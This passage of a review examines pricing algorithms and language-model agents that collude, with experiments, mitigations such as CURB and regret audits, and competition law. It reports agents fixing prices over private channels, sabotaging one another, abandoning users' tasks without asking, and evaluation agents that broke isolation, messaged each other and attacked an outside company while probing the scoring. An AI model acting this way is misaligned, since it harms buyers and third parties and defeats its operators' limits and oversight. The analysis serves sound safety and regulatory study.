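So an agent's writing influences the prices it sets. It is less clear how much the fear of price wars contributes to high prices in ordinary runs, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war. Fish and colleagues argue that agents can have this concern without writing about it, because the inserted warnings had less effect on agents with the first prompt, as if those agents were already cautious.

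Fish and colleagues have weaker evidence that agents punish undercutting. They estimated how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous round. With the first prompt, a 0.10 lower price from the rival was associated with a price about 0.010 lower from the agent in the next round. With the second prompt, the agent's price was only 0.002 lower. They consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

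But competing firms also lower their prices when a rival does. In this market, the price that maximizes a firm's profit for a single round falls from about 1.66 to 1.47 as the rival's price falls from the monopoly level to the Nash level. This is a drop of roughly 0.04 for every 0.10 drop in the rival's price, four times the response the agents showed with the first prompt.

The measured response is also too small to deter undercutting. If both firms charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.70, the estimates for the first prompt imply that its rival would eventually cut its own price by only 0.02. The undercutter's profit would rise from 0.327 to 0.345 per round.

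These estimates average over ordinary price movements, and the agents might react much more strongly to a large, sudden cut. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as was done with Q-learners, would test this directly. This would be easy to do here, since the experimenters can return to any round and change one price.

### Four sellers, four models

Real competitors may use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case in a four-firm version of the same market, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents used the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to its lowest available level. Each received a shortened form of the first prompt above, the results of the last 20 rounds and its own brief notes, and none could send messages.

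Each of the eleven combinations of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if at most five of those rounds included a noticeable price change.

| Sellers | Price index | Profit index | Settled runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 |
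| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 1.03 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.32 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 1.01 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 0.30 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 0.30 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT sellers' profits were below the Nash level, but in 14 of 20 runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that most buyers bought nothing. Profits alone could make this look like fierce competition, so it helps to report both indices.

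Lee concludes that collusion is "a property of the model". The models differ greatly under the same prompt, and some of the differences appear before the sellers have interacted. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. But the prompt may have influenced even these choices. It limited prices to between 0 and 5, and Claude's opening price is the midpoint of that range. Repeating the test with an upper limit of 10 would show whether the opening prices change.

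Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned only about 0.034 per round, less than half the Nash profit. A seller that cut its price to about 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54, roughly 16 times as much. The agents described the outcome in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but overlooking such a large gain is a failure to explore.

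Retaliation is also an unlikely explanation for many of the other high prices. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a seller by at least a cent, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. A firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 while the others stay there raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The agents might react more often to a cut that large, but Lee didn't force one.

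Gemini tended to lead prices, but its rivals earned more. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. The lower price attracted more buyers, so DeepSeek's profit index was 0.87 and Gemini's was 0.59. DeepSeek's index was only 0.24 when it competed with copies of itself, so its high profits in the mixed markets came from the interaction with Gemini.

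Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When all four models competed, Claude came first (0.16), ahead of DeepSeek (0.12), although Lee says the order was the same. A regulator looking for the firm that raised prices could therefore find one that gained less than its rivals.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices or profits. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could be due to chance. On the main statistical test, none of the seven mixtures differed significantly from the average of its component models once Lee corrected for the number of tests. The effect on stability was much clearer, as only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

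The results also show that more talk of price wars does not always go with higher prices. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of its rounds and Claude's in only 4%, but Claude sellers kept prices much higher when competing with each other. Sellers may write about price wars because they are already in one.

Language-model agents can also reduce competition by dividing up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested firms that choose how much of several goods to produce. According to Lee, two firms with different costs each withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply. Competing firms would also specialise to some extent, so the evidence of collusion is specialisation beyond the Nash equilibrium level.

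### Sellers that can talk

Sellers with a chat channel can propose a price to each other. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an auction with three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents. The agents traded for eight rounds, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. They could send private messages but had no instructions about what to discuss.

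Models from every major developer tried to coordinate when acting as sellers. They proposed minimum prices, asked each other not to undercut, and arranged to take turns at the best trades. o3 rated each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10, based on the logs. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, o3 itself in 51%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and GPT-4o in 23%.

This is informal work, and the percentages are not reliable estimates of how often these models would form a cartel. The ratings measure what the agents wrote, not how much more buyers paid. The ratings also cover agreements between a buyer and a seller. In one example, a seller repeatedly asked 40 and a buyer bid 64, so they traded at the midpoint of 52. The analyst model rated this 9 out of 10, though agreeing on a price with a customer is normal outside an auction.

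The prompt may have contributed too. It described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and stated that another system handled risk checks. This could lead an agent to treat the legality of a trade as another system's responsibility, even though it isn't an instruction to collude. Running the same auction without this passage, and again without the chat channel, would help separate the effects of the prompt and the messages.

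Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar result in a pricing game. Three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to "coordinate who covers which niches". By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

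Anthropic says that the agents still colluded without a private channel, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board, but matching prices alone don't show collusion. Competition can also push sellers of identical products to the same price, just above the wholesale cost. The margin over that cost would be more informative, but Anthropic gives neither the prices nor a competitive benchmark. The explicit agreements are therefore better evidence of collusion than the matching prices.

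### When copies make the same choice

Copies of one model can also coordinate without intending to. In another experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. Two copies that see similar information may choose the same price, much as identical UCB bandits did in the tender experiments.

Similar behavior among agents can produce high prices in one setting and a breakdown of cooperation that hurts the agents in another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents adopted the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply lowered their rewards. In a test with a shared job queue, agents flooded the system with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

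Agents can also start conflicts their owners never intended. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The incompatible instructions created a conflict, and the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but most runs with two older models either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled.

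In some of the truces, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and keep the fastest. The agents with slower versions then abandoned the tasks their users had given them. This was probably better than continued sabotage, but the agents made a decision that their users should have made.

### Colluding on paper

In a team with a shared goal, a few members may form a coalition that benefits its own members at the team's expense. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests for such coalitions in *COLOSSEUM*. In these tests, agents divide software tasks among engineers, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospital departments. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and the team's reward $F$ can be calculated for any combination of decisions $\mathbf{x}$.

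The team's *regret* is the reward it lost compared with the best combination $\mathbf{x}^*$:

$$\Delta = F(\mathbf{x}^*) - F(\mathbf{x})$$

If the best allocation of tasks is worth 20 and the agents choose one worth 17, the regret is 3. Poor coordination can also cause regret, so Nakamura and colleagues also measure who bears the loss. An agent's own regret is the amount it could have gained by changing only its own decision. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members. If the members could each have gained 0.5 and the others 2, the advantage is 1.5.

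In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents got a private channel in addition to the team's public one. Their instructions stayed the same, with no hint that they should collude. A language model then rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models this way and compared each with a control group that had no private channel.

| Change when two agents get a private channel | Average | 95% confidence interval |
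|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating of messages | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

The private channel reliably made the agents' conversations look more collusive, but didn't reliably change their actions. The abstract nevertheless says most models showed "a propensity to collude". This probably refers to the 11 of 19 models whose coalition advantage rose at all. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would still rise for at least 11 models about a third of the time.

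Even the increase in the ratings is hard to interpret. It is only half a point, on a scale where 1 means "very weak hints". Some of the messages look like ordinary teamwork, such as one agent suggesting that the two choose different tasks. The private channel also gives the pair more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

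One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a change in its actions. When the researchers increased the number of test cases from 10 to 50, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). But they had picked this model because its first results were high, and the larger sample seems to include those results. A fresh set of test cases would be more convincing.

When explicitly instructed to maximise the pair's joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained some coalition advantage. But agents still often planned in their messages to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents using Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose their tasks first. Better options were available, so the agents apparently carried out their plan badly.

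An agent's role in the team can matter as much as its intentions. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their goals more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. When these coalitions were told to harm the team even at their own expense, they raised its regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. When their goals were instead to benefit themselves, the team's regret was between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as without a coalition.

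The LessWrong ratings also call for caution because agents may not do what they say. A seller that proposes a minimum price may still undercut it in the next round. Agents can also reach high prices without writing anything suspicious, so a test needs to measure outcomes as well as examine messages.

### Agents that worked against their operator

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Unlike competing sellers who collude to raise prices for buyers, these agents coordinated against their operator's limits, and the victim was an outside company.

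According to METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. That suggests a motive but doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from training, the task or the messages between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that individually safe agents may be unsafe as a group, and that copies of a model may go wrong in the same way at the same time. Rerunning the evaluation in a secure simulation, with some agents fully isolated and others able to communicate, would show how much the messages contributed.

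## Reducing the risk: training, market rules and law

Developers can change how pricing agents learn, platforms can change which sellers their customers see, and authorities can audit prices or ban certain practices. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from simulations that use Calvano and colleagues' market model. The simulations show which measures are worth trying, but not how much they would lower real prices.

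### Keeping rivals apart in training

A supplier that sells pricing agents to competing firms can train each customer's agent in a separate simulation, against varied partners, so that rivals never receive agents that learned to price together. This probably helps, since frozen Q-learners lost most of their high prices when they met partners from other training runs. It helps less if the agents keep learning after release, because they can rebuild high prices with a new partner. The main drawback is the extra computing time.

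The supplier should also keep each customer's costs, sales and planned prices out of any critic that trains a rival's agent. A MADDPG critic takes every agent's observations as input, so it can fit an actor to a rival's private information even though the actor never receives that information directly. Nobody has measured how much this raises prices. But central critics had no clear general advantage over local ones in cooperative tasks, so a supplier would probably lose little performance by using local critics.

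Neither precaution matters much if an agent's reward includes a rival's profit, since training then pushes prices up directly.

### A penalty for retaliation

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* introduced a training method called CURB in September 2026. It aims to stop agents from punishing rivals that undercut them. During Q-learning, CURB does the following for each agent:

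1. It keeps a record of the last 500 rounds.
2. It splits the rival's prices in that record at their median and counts those below it as defections.
3. It compares the prices the agent charged right after a defection, $P_D$, with those it charged after other rounds, $P_C$. The measure is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap:

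$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_p |P_D(p) - P_C(p)|$$

4. It subtracts $\lambda \cdot TV$ from the agent's reward, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Every 100 rounds, it adds five invented experiences in which the agent undercuts its rival, earns the extra profit and meets no retaliation.

Suppose that after a high price from its rival, an agent charges 1.78 in 90% of rounds and 1.54 in the other 10%. After a low price, it charges 1.78 in 40% of rounds and 1.54 in 60%. The distance between these two distributions is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.10, which is a tenth of the monopoly profit because the method scales rewards so that the monopoly profit is 1.

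In the standard two-firm market, the average profit index over 20 training runs was 0.88 without CURB and 0.003 with $\lambda = 0.2$. Prices fell from about 1.82 to 1.47, the Nash price. A penalty of 0.05 had almost no effect. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone barely reduced it. CURB also worked with three firms and in a Cournot market at $\lambda = 0.5$, and it substantially reduced collusion between deep Q-learners.

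The theory behind CURB guarantees less than these results show. Its main theorem rules out equilibria that include punishment if the penalty is strong enough. In this market, that requires a $\lambda$ of about 1 or more, but the experiments used 0.05 to 0.5. The theorem also doesn't rule out two agents always charging the monopoly price, which is why the method needs the invented experiences.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that Q-learning will find a policy with a lower penalty if one exists. The penalty depends on the last 500 rounds, so the price an agent picks in any one round barely changes it, and the agent gets little information about how to reduce it. The penalty may work partly by lowering the Q-values of the prices an agent uses most, which would make the agent try others.

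CURB can also penalise ordinary competition. Total variation distance ignores how far apart two prices are, so an agent that always responds to a low price by moving from 1.50 to 1.46 gets the same penalty as one that starts a price war. Creating the invented experiences requires a formula for demand, which real firms have to estimate. Firms also have little reason to adopt the method voluntarily, since their profit falls by about 31% when the profit index drops from 0.88 to 0.003.

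### Rules for online marketplaces

A marketplace decides which offers its customers see, so it can reward sellers for cutting prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) tests two such rules on pairs of Q-learning sellers. The simple rule shows customers only the cheaper seller. The dynamic rule also keeps that seller in place in later rounds unless it raises its price or its rival undercuts it by more than 0.30. This makes it hard for the rival to punish a seller for cutting a high price.

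The table gives the prices before and after each rule, calculated from the percentage changes that Johnson and colleagues report. The simple rule applied to all customers. The dynamic rule applied to 96% of customers in one market and 99% in the other, the shares at which it worked best.

| | No steering | Simple rule | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distinct products ($\mu = 0.25$): price** | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
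| Change in buyers' benefit | | −7% | +25% |
| **Similar products ($\mu = 0.05$): price** | 1.74 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| Change in buyers' benefit | | +35% | +75% |

The simple rule lowered prices in both markets, but it hurt buyers in the market with distinct products, where losing a choice of product outweighed the lower price. In this model, losing one of two equally priced products is as bad for buyers as a price rise of $\mu \ln 2$. That is 0.17 for the distinct products, more than the price cut of 0.12, but only 0.03 for the similar products, whose price fell by 0.14.

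The results also depend on how the sellers learn. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 70% of customers seeing only one seller. For distinct products, the simple rule benefited buyers in 13% of the combinations and the dynamic rule in 68%. The dynamic rule worked much less well when it applied to every customer, because the hidden seller then earned nothing over a wide range of prices and had no signal to learn from. The version published in 2023 also concludes that large gains may require rules that depend on past prices and treat sellers unequally.

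Favouring one seller makes it hard for a newcomer to replace it. If the favoured seller charges 1.38, the newcomer has to charge less than 1.08, barely above the unit cost of 1. A platform that takes a share of sales also may not want lower prices. For distinct products, lower prices would reduce its revenue unless each 1% gain in buyers' benefit brought in about 2% more customers.

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) have the platform learn a rule for which sellers to show buyers. The platform sets a price threshold and shows every seller priced at or below it, so buyers can still choose among products. In each training episode, two Q-learning sellers first adapt to the rule for 50,000 rounds. The platform's reward is the buyers' benefit over the next 30 rounds. A full training run of 50 million rounds took 18 hours on one processor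 core.

Both sellers ended up at the lowest price above cost, about 1.24, and customers saw both products. The buyers' benefit was about 0.94 per potential buyer, compared with 0.71 at the ordinary Nash price. The platform's critic had access to the sellers' Q-tables at first, but the method worked just as well without them.

However, the sellers could choose from only five prices, and 1.24 was the only one between their cost and the next price up, 1.53. A threshold between 1.24 and 1.53 therefore leaves 1.24 as their only profitable choice. Such a threshold acts as a price cap, and it fails if the platform misjudges costs. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' costs after training, a rule with one fixed threshold showed customers no products. A rule that adjusted its threshold to the sellers' current prices performed much better, provided that its training had included random prices.

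A learning regulator can also reduce welfare. Brero and colleagues report that when Abada and Lambin tried one in simulated electricity markets, welfare was lower than under collusion.

Some remedies change the market without steering customers. According to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Banchio and Skrzypacz disrupted collusion in advertising auctions by making the winner pay the second-highest bid instead of its own. In the paper's own Cournot tests, hiding rivals' exact output only partly reduced collusion. In shops, hiding prices from rivals would usually mean hiding them from buyers too.

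### Auditing a seller's prices

An auditor can also look for collusion in a seller's records without seeing its software. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed a test based on *calibrated regret*, the extra profit a seller could have earned by consistently replacing each of its prices with another:

$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_t}\left[u_t(\sigma(p)) - u_t(p)\right]$$

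Here $\pi_t$ is the distribution from which the seller draws its price in round $t$, $u_t(p)$ is its profit at price $p$ given its rivals' prices in that round, and $\sigma$ assigns a replacement to each price. If two sellers always charge 1.775 in the standard market, each earns 0.322 but could have earned 0.353 by charging 1.60. The regret is 0.031 per round, nearly 10% of profit. If both sellers always charge the Nash price, the regret is zero.

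The calculation leaves out any retaliation that the lower price might have provoked. A seller therefore fails the audit whether the threat of retaliation keeps its price high or it hasn't learned to compete. This avoids the dispute over what Q-learners have learned, but it also means failing the audit doesn't prove collusion.

A weaker measure, *best-in-hindsight regret*, compares the seller's results with those of a single fixed price. Suppose a seller charges 10 on busy days and 6 on quiet ones. It would have earned more at 9 and 5, but the weaker measure would miss this if no single price for all days would have earned more than 10 and 6 did. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller leads another to charge prices above the competitive level while both pass a test based on this measure.

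The auditor needs the price, the quantity sold and the distribution $\pi_t$ for every round. Random variation in prices reveals what other prices would have earned. The 2024 version required sellers to give every possible price some chance in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement, but for any price a seller never tries, it uses the highest sales consistent with the data.

A competitive seller can still fail under that assumption. If it always charges the Nash price of 1.473 and sells to 47% of potential buyers, its records don't rule out that it would have sold just as much at 1.90 and earned 0.42 instead of 0.22. To pass, it would have to try other prices, which would lose it some profit. The test also needs a lot of data, so Hartline and colleagues consider it best suited to online markets with frequent sales.

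Sellers can fool the audit by overstating their costs. In the example above, a price of 1.775 would be the Nash price if each unit cost about 1.35 instead of 1. A seller passes if its regret is low at any cost the auditor considers plausible. Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learners configured with their true costs could pass this way when the auditor accepted too wide a range of costs. They suggest investigating costs in each market, and note that authorities could require suppliers of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter.

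A seller might also manipulate a low-regret rival into charging more. The manipulator then has high regret, so the auditor would need to test both sellers. The test could also flag ordinary price leadership. In the earlier example where one firm set its price first, the leader's regret is about 7% of its profit, although it made no threat and no agreement.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

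Under US law, high prices alone do not prove illegal price-fixing. The Sherman Act of 1890 requires an agreement between firms, and Hartline and colleagues explain that courts usually look for communication. The main EU rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers agreements and *concerted practices*. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, even without a formal agreement.

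The requirement of an agreement protects firms that watch their rivals and respond independently. For example, a petrol station may match the price across the road. A court can forbid a specific agreement between the two stations, but it couldn't sensibly order one to ignore the other's price.

Competition law works well when people use software to run a cartel. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority found that two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. In August 2016, the authority fined Trod £163,371. GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The software made no legal difference, since the owners had made the agreement themselves.

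Two Q-learners that reach high prices on their own leave no evidence of an agreement. Their owners may never have communicated, and neither may know why its agent keeps prices high. Current US law generally doesn't treat this as illegal collusion.

### Shared pricing software

Shared tools fall between these two cases because a supplier connects the competing firms. Harrington (2024) cites the Competition and Markets Authority's warning that if enough of an industry used a single algorithm, this could create both the ability and the incentive to raise prices.

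In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage from using competitors' non-public data to recommend current rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only once the data was at least 12 months old, and would have to accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement required court approval and included no admission of wrongdoing.

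*Gibson v. Cendyn* shows the limits of this approach. Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. In August 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against the guests, holding that the separate licences did not restrain trade. The case on appeal did not involve hotels sharing confidential data through the software, and the hotels could reject its recommendations. The court did not rule on whether the hotels had agreed with each other, because the guests had dropped that claim.

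California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all industries. It applies to pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, or coerce another firm into adopting its recommended price. The first ban adds little, because such agreements were already illegal. The larger change is that plaintiffs can now proceed with a lawsuit without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action.

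New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only rental housing but is stricter. It targets software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on such recommendations can be liable even if they have never spoken to each other. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates free speech. In 2024, San Francisco had already banned the use of such tools to set rents.

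In the EU, a shared system can be evidence of a concerted practice. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice ruled that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part, unless they distanced themselves from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply the same general rules to pricing algorithms. It would still be hard to apply Article 101 to two independent learners that share no supplier and exchange no information.

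Later rulings or amendments may have changed the position in these places, so a firm should check the current rules before releasing an agent.

### How strict the rules should be

Stricter rules would cover harm that the law misses by requiring an agreement between firms. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that algorithms can raise prices even in competitive markets, and that one firm with a superior algorithm can start the increase. A law aimed only at collusion would not prevent such increases.

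In US antitrust law, a *per se* rule bans a practice whatever its effects in a given case, while under the *rule of reason* a court weighs the practice's effects on the market. An authority taking the per se approach could ban every algorithm that fails a standard test. Under the rule of reason, it would examine each seller's costs and customers, which would be slower but fairer.

The main objection to broad bans is that they would also remove useful software. Pricing tools help firms respond to changes in cost and demand, and some make markets more competitive. Hartline and colleagues criticise San Francisco's ban for this reason. A regret audit is narrower, but it can still fail a seller whose software performs poorly without colluding. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because a firm that wants to maximise profit has better software available. Their argument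 is less convincing for a small shop with few sales, which may be unable to tell whether its software works well.

The evidence best supports strict limits on sharing rivals' non-public data, since firms can set prices without it and it is clear how sharing it can help them coordinate. Mandatory audits are more reasonable for large online sellers than for small ones. The evidence gives much less support for punishing a firm solely because its agent charged a high price in a simulation.

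### A check before release

Suppose a supplier has trained a pricing agent for the standard two-firm market and plans to sell it to competing shops. The table lists the measurements in order, with made-up values.

| Measurement | Example reading | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward and training data | Own profit only, no private data from rivals | Continue. If the reward included a rival's profit, retrain first. |
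| 2. Price index over 50 training runs, with controls that lack memory or patience | 0.60, controls 0.05 | Prices are supracompetitive, and memory or patience contributes. The cause is still open. |
| 3. Calibrated regret | 0.025 per round, 8% of profit | The agent would probably fail a regret audit. |
| 4. Price index with new partners, first frozen and then after 10,000 rounds of learning | 0.15, then 0.45 | Don't release the agent with learning switched on. |
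| 5. A forced price cut and a forced price rise | The agent lowers its price after both | It reacts to unusual prices, but this doesn't show that it recognises undercutting. |
| 6. Best response to the frozen agent, and a new learner trained against it | Best response gains 12%, learner gains 9% | A rival could profit by deviating, so any threat is weak. Prices may still stay high until one does. |

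The fifth measurement includes a price rise because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learners retaliate against those too.

Given these results, the supplier should not release the agent. Measurements 2 and 4 suggest that buyers would overpay, even if the last two leave the cause uncertain. Freezing the agent would reduce the risk with new partners, but an index of 0.15 is still higher than in the controls.

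Suppose the supplier retrains the agent against more varied partners and repeats the whole check. The price index is now 0.05 with familiar partners and 0.06 with new ones, and it rises only to 0.08 with further learning. Regret is about 0.1% of profit. These results would justify a limited release to a few shops that don't compete with each other. The supplier should log each price, the quantity sold, the cost the shop entered and the probability the agent gave each possible price, so that an auditor can later calculate regret from real sales.

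If two competing shops want the agent, the supplier should repeat measurements 2 to 4 with the shops' actual number of rivals and realistic costs, and recalculate the benchmark prices. A software update or a change in how often prices change is also a reason to repeat the measurements. For a language-model agent, the supplier should test every prompt it intends to offer, with and without a message channel, because rewording a prompt can by itself raise prices substantially.
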